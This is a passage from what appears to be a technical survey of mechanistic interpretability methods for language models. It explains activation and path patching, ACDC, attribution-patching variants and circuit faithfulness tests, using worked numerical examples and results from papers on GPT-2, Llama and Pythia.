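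Without such a filter, $G$ can be close to zero, which makes the normalised scores unreliable. Suppose a patch changes the logit difference by 3 on a pair with $G = 6$, and by 0.2 on a pair with $G = 0.1$. The scores are 0.5 and 2, so their average is 1.25, even though the second change is tiny. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives $3.2/6.1$, or 0.52, which is a better summary. Wu and colleagues saw this problem in a score with the same kind of denominator. A circuit's score on one sentence missed the ideal value of 1 by about 20, while most sentences from the same template scored well. The extreme values mostly came from sentences where the full model's output barely differed between the two prompts.

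*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read numbers from bar charts, reports that no gap in its data was below one millionth. This rules out division by zero but not inflated scores. The study also deals well with numbers that take several tokens. Its score adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, because two different numbers can start with the same token.

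### Noise or a second prompt

Causal tracing finds a peak in the middle layers for facts in GPT-2 XL, but the peak nearly disappears when a second prompt replaces the noise. Zhang and Nanda also compared the two methods on individual heads. In one task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. They corrupted the "45" either by adding noise or by changing it to "01". Using the logit difference as the metric, they detected five heads with the swap and eight with noise, but only three heads were in both sets. Earlier studies with more thorough methods had identified four of the five heads from the swap, and noise missed two of those four.

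Noise can even reverse the apparent role of a head. In the task with two names, head 0.10 helps the model detect that a name is repeated. But with noise on the repeated name, the head appeared to hurt the right answer on two of the three metrics. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda recommend using a second prompt whenever possible, and adding noise only when no suitable replacement exists or the tokens won't line up. The evidence supports this for finding attention heads, where results can be compared with other studies. For locating facts, there is no independently known answer, so a sharper or flatter peak doesn't show which method is correct.

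### Choosing a metric

The output measure can also determine which components researchers find. Probability is easy to understand but depends exponentially on the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logit difference is a roughly linear function of that sum. It also excludes components that raise both names' logits equally, such as a head that only signals that the next word should be a name.

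Measuring probability can also hide components that oppose the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the right name's average probability was 0.48 in the clean run and fell to 0.03 when they swapped the repeated name. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, and a head counted as detected only if its effect was below −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither harmful head using probability, but still could using the logit difference.

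The metric affects claims about facts too. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject and divided the total by the corresponding total for the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Second prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues identified the last subject token as an important site using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. If the metric is changed to the logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect. The last subject token may still be important, but the effect looks much less concentrated there.

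In recent work, Sun and colleagues still used probability, ranking components by how much restoring each one raised the probability of the right answer. In Llama-3, head 17.24 had the largest effect, an average of 47 percentage points, while most components had almost none. Copying only the head's attention weights, so that it read from the same places as in the clean run, had an effect of 42 points. This is strong evidence that the head matters, but the claim that only a few heads matter is less certain, because probability exaggerates effects near the point where the answer changes and understates others. The right answer also starts with a low probability in these runs, so the ranking could miss components whose clean activations would lower it further.

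The logit difference can also rise when a patch only damages the model. In the worked example, a patch that left the model with no preference between the names would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0. This would give a denoising score of $2/6$, or 0.33, even though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately to see whether Mary's rose or John's fell.

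Control patches help with the same problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares the effect of each patch with the effect of patching the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. It also copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different random words. If that patch works equally well, the activations must carry information that doesn't depend on the particular words.

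Accuracy is too coarse for exploring. In the worked example, restoring the head changes the answer and corrupting it doesn't, so by accuracy the head would score 1 for denoising and 0 for noising. KL divergence instead measures how far the model's full output distribution is from that of the clean run. It can detect both helpful and harmful components, but it also responds to changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

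### Zero, mean or another prompt

Researchers without a suitable pair can ablate a component instead. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another prompt, so it is the same as noising when that prompt is the corrupted prompt in a pair.

These replacements can give very different results. Suppose the head in the worked example outputs a single number, 11 on the clean prompt and 10 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference in the clean run is that number minus 7.

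| Replacement | Head's output | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 | |
| Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 10.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −7 | −11 |

Most of the head's output is the same on both prompts, and the rest of the model is adjusted to it. Zero ablation removes that constant part as well, so the head appears eleven times as important as it does under noising. The model depends on the head's usual output, but only a small part of that output distinguishes Mary from John.

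This sensitivity to constant activity is sometimes useful. In the toy model, it reveals component $C$, whose activity is the same on both prompts. Averaging over a wider range of text might also reveal $C$, if its activity varies there.

Zero has no special meaning for most components, however, and may be far from any value they normally take. The mean is usually closer, but it can also be unrealistic. For example, component $A$ in the toy model is always $+1$ or $-1$, so its mean of 0 never occurs. An activation from another prompt is a value the component does produce, although it may not fit with the rest of the run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching with a second prompt in most situations. Similarly, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, uses noising by default and suggests zero ablation when no contrastive pair is available.

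### Misleading comments in computer code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied this advice to models that read code. They studied what happens when a comment or function name contradicts what the code does. They wrote 45 short Python programs, each in three versions. In one, the description and the code agree. Another changes the description, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code, for example from 0 to 1. Each change takes the same number of tokens in all four models they tested, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

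The models had to predict each program's output. Their accuracy was on average 39.7 percentage points lower when the description and the code disagreed, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading description. To trace the conflict, Abdelsalam and colleagues copied the residual stream between the matching and conflicting versions, one layer and one token at a time, in both directions. They scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two candidate answers it transferred.

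| Where they patched | Median best score | Typical layer of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| The changed words or numbers | 1.01 | 2 |
| Intermediate tokens with a score of at least 0.3 | 0.52 | 10–11 |
| The last token of the prompt | 1.00 | 23–26 |

Almost any transformer would give results close to those in the first and last rows. In the earliest layers, the two runs differ only at the changed tokens, so copying the states at those tokens transfers nearly everything. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the state at the last token, so copying that state must transfer everything.

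The middle row is more informative because it shows that information about the conflict passes through a few intermediate tokens, such as the 0 in a test for even numbers. The median run had only one such token, although the average was 3.67. The score of 0.52 leaves out every token below 0.3 and uses the best layer for each run, so it doesn't describe a typical intermediate token.

Abdelsalam and colleagues also excluded pairs with a gap below 0.1 logits to avoid inflated scores. This threshold is low, because at a gap of 0.1 a patch needs to move the logit difference by only 0.03 to score 0.3. Small gaps are likely in this dataset, because each pair had to produce the intended conflict in only one of the four models. The researchers did repeat the analysis with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25.

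The same sequence of layers appeared in both patching directions, and a similar one appeared when the models wrote tests for the programs. This is good evidence about where the changed information travels, but it doesn't identify the heads or MLP layers that move it. The experiment also can't fully explain why a model's answer follows the description rather than the code. When the prompts differ only in the description, patching can't isolate the code's contribution to the answer.

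## From single components to a whole circuit

Ranking components by their patching scores gives a list, but a circuit also includes the connections between them. Suppose patching shows that an early head and a late head both affect the answer. The early head might work only by supplying information to the late one, or it might act on the output directly, and the two scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

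Path patching can, because it alters what one component sends to another and leaves everything else it sends unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose outputs add to a running sum as in the residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. If each path gets its own copy of the input, researchers can corrupt one path at a time:

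$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

For example, let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ triple its own, and let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. The clean output is 12. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ changes $x_1$ and $x_3$ to 0 and lowers the output by 8. Path patching shows that 6 of the 8 passes through $f_1$ and 2 goes straight to the output. These effects add up to the total because both functions are linear, unlike a real model's layers.

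### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the sentences about Mary and John. They paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names. To test the connection from a head to some later receiver, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on both sentences and saved the activations.
2. They ran the original sentence again with the head's output from the other sentence, holding every other head at its original value, and recorded what the receiver would now get as input.
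3. They ran the original sentence once more, changed only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let the model compute everything after it.

The resulting change in the logit difference measures the effect of that connection. Step 2 recomputes the MLP layers, so a "direct" connection between two heads can still pass through the MLP layers between them.

A receiver can be a head's query, key or value rather than the whole head. Each head computes a query at the position where it writes, and a key and a value at every position it can read. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the value is the content the head copies. An earlier head can therefore influence which positions a later head attends to, by changing the later head's query or keys, or what the later head copies, by changing its values.

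Wang and colleagues started at the logits, corrupting each head's direct connection to them. The logit difference fell most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, and rose for 10.7 and 11.10. To check that name movers copy names, they passed the representation of a name through each head's weights and looked at which tokens ranked highest. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

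Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and tested connections into the name movers' queries. The connections from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effect, and corrupting them shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". They called these four S-inhibition heads, because they reduce attention to the subject.

These four heads mostly attend to the second "John", so the next step was to find what put useful information there. Tracing the connections into their values led to two heads that attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John" ("went" in the running example). Induction heads generally continue repeated patterns by finding what followed a word the last time it appeared. To do this, they need information about which word came before "went".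 Tracing the connections into their keys led to heads 2.2 and 4.11, which supply that information.

The final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role | Connections that led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they look at | To the logits |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they look at | To the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn name movers away from the repeated name | To the name movers' queries |
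| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" appeared before | To the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition through "went" | To the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record that "John" came before "went" | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing | To the logits, after removing the name movers |

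The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that reversed one or both signals. They found that the model uses both, but position matters more. Reversing the position changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name only lowered it to 1.77. Reversing both gave −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had originally favored "Mary".

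The evidence for the connections in this circuit comes from interventions. The components' roles are less certain because they were inferred partly from attention patterns. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads' output serves as a position signal. They also left the MLP layers out of the circuit, although the model can't do the task when all MLP layers after the first are removed.

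Path patching can also test a whole explanation at once, by corrupting every path that the explanation calls unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads in a model with two attention layers. In the standard explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head uses that mark. This explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss, where 0% means corrupting everything that passes through those heads. Allowing more first-layer heads to process the tokens involved raised the figure to 49%. Researchers thought they understood this mechanism well, but the standard explanation left out much of what the induction heads depend on.

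### Removing connections one at a time

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its heads, MLP layers, input and output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph $G$ and works from the output towards the input. At each component, it tries removing each incoming edge by replacing what the edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far, the algorithm removes the edge for good when

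$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without edge}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph, averaged over many prompts. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. When the task was to give a war an end year later than its start year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

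ACDC bases every decision on a measured intervention, but each measurement depends on what the algorithm has already removed. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one edge at a time in the full model would make both look unimportant. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, which makes the other essential, so it keeps that one. This gives a working circuit, but the order of testing determines which edge it contains. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results.

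ACDC's results also depended on the metric and the replacement activations. With the logit difference, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because removing a component that works against the right answer improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. In two small transformers built to run a known program, ACDC did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered the whole circuit when it replaced activations with zeros.

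### Estimating a patch from a gradient

ACDC needs roughly one run of the model for every edge, on every prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, avoids this by assuming that the output changes in a straight line as an activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. The slope of that line is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every activation at once. If $y$ is the logit difference, the estimated effect of restoring component $j$ is

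$$\hat\Delta_j = \left(a_j^{\text{clean}} - a_j^{\text{corr}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{a_j}\, y(x_{\text{corr}}).$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimates that it would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The approximation works fairly well for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, but badly for the residual stream, where a patch changes a lot at once. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test with real interventions.

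Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate from components to connections. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$\hat\Delta_{u \to v} = \left(a_u^{\text{corr}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{\text{input of } v}\, y(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The difference is the change in $u$'s output, and the gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to $v$'s input. Here the gradient comes from the clean run, so the score estimates the effect of corrupting the edge. EAP keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

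EAP's scores can be far from the effects they are meant to estimate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the measured effects of patching. The $R^2$ was only 0.27, and the scores tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. Yet on two of the three tasks, EAP's circuits were closer than ACDC's to the ones people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to remove most edges and then ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone.

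### When the gradient is flat

A gradient describes the slope at one point, and that slope can be zero even when the whole change has a large effect. Suppose a component's activation is 5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. It raises Mary's logit by its own value up to 2.2, after which a further increase makes no difference:

$$y = \min(a,\ 2.2).$$

Corrupting the component lowers $y$ from 2.2 to 0. But the curve is flat at $a = 5$, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. Taking the gradient at the corrupted end, where the slope is 1, overestimates the effect as 5 instead of 2.2.

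Integrated gradients, a method that earlier researchers developed to find which parts of an input matter, averages the slope at several points between the two values:

| Method | Activations where it takes the slope | Slopes | Estimated effect of corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patch | | | −2.2 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −2 |

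The average slope is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change of −5 gives −2. With more steps the estimate approaches −2.2.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

$$\hat\Delta_{u \to v} = \left(a_u^{\text{corr}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{input of } v}\, y\!\left(e_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})\right).$$

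Here $e$ stands for the embeddings. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. It also works with KL divergence as the metric. EAP doesn't, because it takes its gradients at the clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is therefore zero.

EAP-IG's scores are still estimates, however many steps it uses. In the example, only one activation changes, but EAP-IG changes the whole input, so the rest of the model changes along with the component. A real patch changes one thing and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

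### Other ways the estimate fails

Attention heads are prone to flat gradients. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query barely changes that attention, but a full patch might redirect it completely. *AtP* (2024) proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly after a change to a query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the computation. For components whose positive and negative effects almost cancel, it proposes randomly dropping parts of the gradient during the backward pass.

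Adding up scores can also cause cancellation. Most automated methods give an edge one score for the whole prompt, so an edge with a score of 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this effect in GPT-2 small on the sentences with two names. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation between positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same ranking method to different samples of prompts. They propose scoring each position separately. When prompts vary in length, they group tokens by their role in the sentence, so "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject.

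Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to predict which estimates are wrong. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the error of the plain gradient estimate is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. They use the size of this first term relative to the estimate as a reliability score:

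$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. The workflow estimates every component's effect, flags the components with high scores, and corrects their estimates by adding $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. The correction must account for the rest of the network, because the curvature of a neuron's own function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature that matters.

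The correction fails in the flat example because the curve is straight at $a=5$, so $H$ is zero and the corrected estimate is still 0. Zhang and Wang would flag this component anyway, because they treat an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable. They also have a version that splits the change into steps, which would give −2 with five steps.

The compute is harder to justify. A correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes. If each flagged component needs its own correction, as the formulas suggest, a real patch would use less compute, since it takes only one forward pass. It would also have no approximation error.

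### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the components that contributed. In practice, RelP treats certain parts of the calculation as constants on the backward pass, including attention weights, the scaling factor in normalisation, and part of each neuron's activation function.

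GPT-2's neurons, for example, apply the function $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP treats this factor as fixed. At $x=-0.75$, the function's output is −0.17 and its slope is almost exactly zero. Changing $x$ to 0 raises the output by 0.17, but the ordinary gradient predicts almost no change. RelP multiplies the change of 0.75 by $\Phi(-0.75)=0.227$ and gets 0.17, which is correct. But RelP is still an estimate and can get the sign wrong. If $x$ changes to −1.5 instead, the output rises by 0.07, while RelP predicts a fall of 0.17.

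On real models, RelP can be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patches on 100 pairs of sentences with two names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

However, RelP holds attention weights fixed, so it ignores any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads influence the name movers in this way. A high correlation over all components doesn't rule out such omissions, because a few large effects can produce it.

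### Features instead of heads

An attention head or MLP layer can do several unrelated things, so a circuit made of them may show which parts matter without showing what they contribute. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses SAE features as the units instead. An SAE reproduces an activation only roughly, so the method adds an error term for whatever the SAE misses. The SAE's reconstruction and the error term sum exactly to the original activation, so the model's output stays the same, and researchers can patch each feature and the error term as nodes in the circuit. The error term accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and leaving it out could hide part of the mechanism.

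There are far too many features to patch one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimate each feature's effect with attribution patching or with integrated gradients over ten steps. They keep the features whose effects are above a threshold and estimate the connections between them in a similar way. Their version of integrated gradients blends activations, whereas EAP-IG blends inputs. They found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

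One of their circuits shows how Pythia-70M chooses a verb after "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote a matching verb. Others detect the end of the phrase about the managers and carry the main subject's number past it. The circuit has 86 nodes, few enough to read, but it preserved only 21% of the model's performance when they set everything outside it to average values.

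Fine-grained units also let researchers remove one influence and leave others. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using data in which gender always predicted the profession. A person then looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. This intervention confirmed that the features affected the classifier's decisions.

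### Do circuits need learned features?

Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes in a feature circuit could explain most of the model's performance on verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But they counted any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates of an MLP layer's output. That output mixes the layer's actual neurons, so one of them can affect every coordinate.

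*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built circuits from neuron activations, before the MLP layer combines them. In Llama 3.1 8B, these circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. Scoring neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's verb agreement almost perfectly.

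Using neurons as the components of a circuit requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error, but the circuit can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues also selected the connections between neurons, they kept about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour.

The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. These results support the proposed roles, but they don't show that the 23 neurons are the whole mechanism, because the researchers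 chose both the neurons and the strength of each intervention.

### Tracing a single prompt

Path patching, ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all need a second prompt or set of prompts. Marks et al. and Arora et al. also have single-prompt versions of their methods, which estimate the effect of setting each activation to zero. In the toy model, setting components to zero reveals $C$, which comparing the two prompts misses, but it gives $A$ and $C$ the same score. A single-prompt version therefore can't separate the components that determine the choice of "Mary" over "John" from those the model needs for both answers.

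ACC++, which Franco and colleagues used to trace a separate circuit for each sentence, needs neither a second prompt nor a zero baseline. It asks why a head looks at a particular token. Before the model turns them into weights, a head's attention scores have the form

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s,$$

where $x_d$ is the residual stream at the position where the head writes, $x_s$ is the stream at the position it reads, and $\Omega$ is a matrix from the head's weights. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, one for each position. The stream is also a sum of earlier components' outputs. ACC++ combines these two facts to divide the score into many small signals, each of which is what one earlier component writes along one direction.

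The method then ranks the signals by their estimated contribution to the attention weight, using integrated gradients, and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The weight depends on how a token's score compares with the other tokens' scores. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. Removing a signal that adds 2 to both scores changes nothing, while removing one that adds 2 only to the first token's score reduces that token's share to 50%. The method starts with components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats the process for each earlier head it finds. For the sentences with two names, the circuits in GPT-2 small average 85 components and 154 connections.

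ACC++ recomputes the attention weight after each removal, so its result is exact for that one head. But it doesn't rerun the model to see whether the answer changes. In separate tests, Franco and colleagues did remove some of the signals from the model, which often affected its performance. The method also explains only attention. An MLP layer can appear as the source of a signal, but the circuit doesn't show what caused the layer to produce it.

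### Which scores still need an intervention

| Method | Input it needs | What its score represents |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | A pair | Measured effect of a connection on the answer |
| ACDC | Pairs | Measured effect of an edge, given the edges already removed |
| Attribution patching and EAP | A pair | Estimate from the gradient in one run |
| EAP-IG | A pair | Estimate from gradients at several blends of the two inputs |
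| RelP | A pair, or one prompt and a zero baseline | Estimate from a modified gradient |
| Sparse feature circuits | A pair, or one prompt and a zero baseline | Estimate for each feature and connection |
| Neuron circuits | A pair, or one prompt and a zero baseline | Estimate for each neuron and connection |
| ACC++ | One prompt | Computed effect on one head's attention, not on the answer |

Researchers can check an estimate by actually patching the highest-scoring components. This removes false positives but can't find important components that the estimate scored too low, because those are never patched. *AtP* suggests also patching random groups of the low-scoring components. If these patches have little effect, researchers can put a statistical limit on how large the missed effects are likely to be, without testing every component.

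## Whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour, and whether it is the only one

Search methods such as ACDC and EAP-IG always return a circuit, so researchers need a separate test of whether it explains the behaviour. The basic test keeps the circuit's activations clean, corrupts everything else and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Even if a circuit passes, many other circuits may pass too.

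### Four criteria

Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything in circuit $C$ has its clean activation and everything else has a corrupted one. Let $M$ be the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, where every activation is corrupted. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose that three heads determine a model's preference for "Mary" over "John" and that their contributions simply add up:

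| | Clean activation | Corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +3 | −2 |
| Head 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Head 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Logit difference | 4 | −2 |

Head 3 works against the right answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. If the circuit contains only heads 1 and 2, head 3 contributes its corrupted value of +1, so the logit difference is $3+2+1=6$. Faithfulness is then $(6+2)/(4+2)$, or 133%. Head 1 alone scores 83%, and all three heads together score 100%.

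A score of 133% is no better than one of 67%. The model assigns "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John", but the circuit assigns it about 400 times the probability, because it leaves out the head that reduces this preference. Averages can hide such errors, since a circuit that scores 133% on half of the prompts and 67% on the other half averages 100%.

Faithfulness shows whether a circuit is sufficient. To test necessity, researchers corrupt the circuit and leave everything else clean. The remaining score, $f(M \setminus C)$, should be close to zero. For heads 1 and 2 it is −33%. Faithfulness and the remaining score add up to 100% in this example, but they need not in a real model, because components interact.

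Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing it doesn't need. The simplest measure is its size as a share of the model's connections, $|C|/|M|$. Completeness means that it leaves out nothing the model could use for the task. Wang and colleagues, who found the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, defined it by damaging the circuit and the full model in the same way. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

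$$\left| m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \right|$$

should be small.

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why completeness matters. Components $P$ and $Q$ each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit $\{P\}$ is perfectly faithful when the researcher sets $Q$ to zero. But removing $P$ from the full model doesn't change the output, because $Q$ still copies the input, whereas removing $P$ from the circuit leaves no component to copy it. So $\{P\}$ is incomplete by the definition of Wang and colleagues, and $\{P,Q\}$ is complete.

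A simple test of minimality would then reject $\{P,Q\}$, because removing either component alone has no effect. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting a component as needed if removing it has an effect after some other part of the circuit has been removed. Both definitions are hard to check exhaustively, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

### What replaces the rest of the model

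Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes to the method:

| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
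| Ablate at every token, not just where the circuit says a head is inactive | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, so ablating connections at those tokens is the closest test of their hypothesis, and this test gave a median score well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts under any one method, so the circuit reproduced the model's average behaviour better than its behaviour on individual sentences.

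Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's activation with its activation from another prompt has no effect, but replacing it with zero breaks the program.

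ACDC had fully recovered compiled circuits only with zero ablation because the reference circuits included connections that matter only under that ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared ACDC and two other methods with the circuits that matter under the ablation they used, all three recovered them perfectly. Reports of a faithfulness score therefore need to describe the ablation, and two scores are comparable only if their ablations match.

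### Formal tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the criteria into three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's score after the circuit is removed is statistically unrelated to its original score. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with the effect of removing a connection from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful.

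They applied the tests to two compiled transformers and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
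| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues add that the four circuits are still far from being random parts of the model. Removing 20% of the connections from two of them hardly affected how well those two approximated the model.

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on every prompt. A circuit that always gives 2.99 fails, because the model always does better. A circuit that gives 13 on half the prompts and −7 on the rest passes, although it is wrong half the time. Passing any of the three tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes when the data contain too little evidence against it, which is more likely with few prompts.

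### A common benchmark

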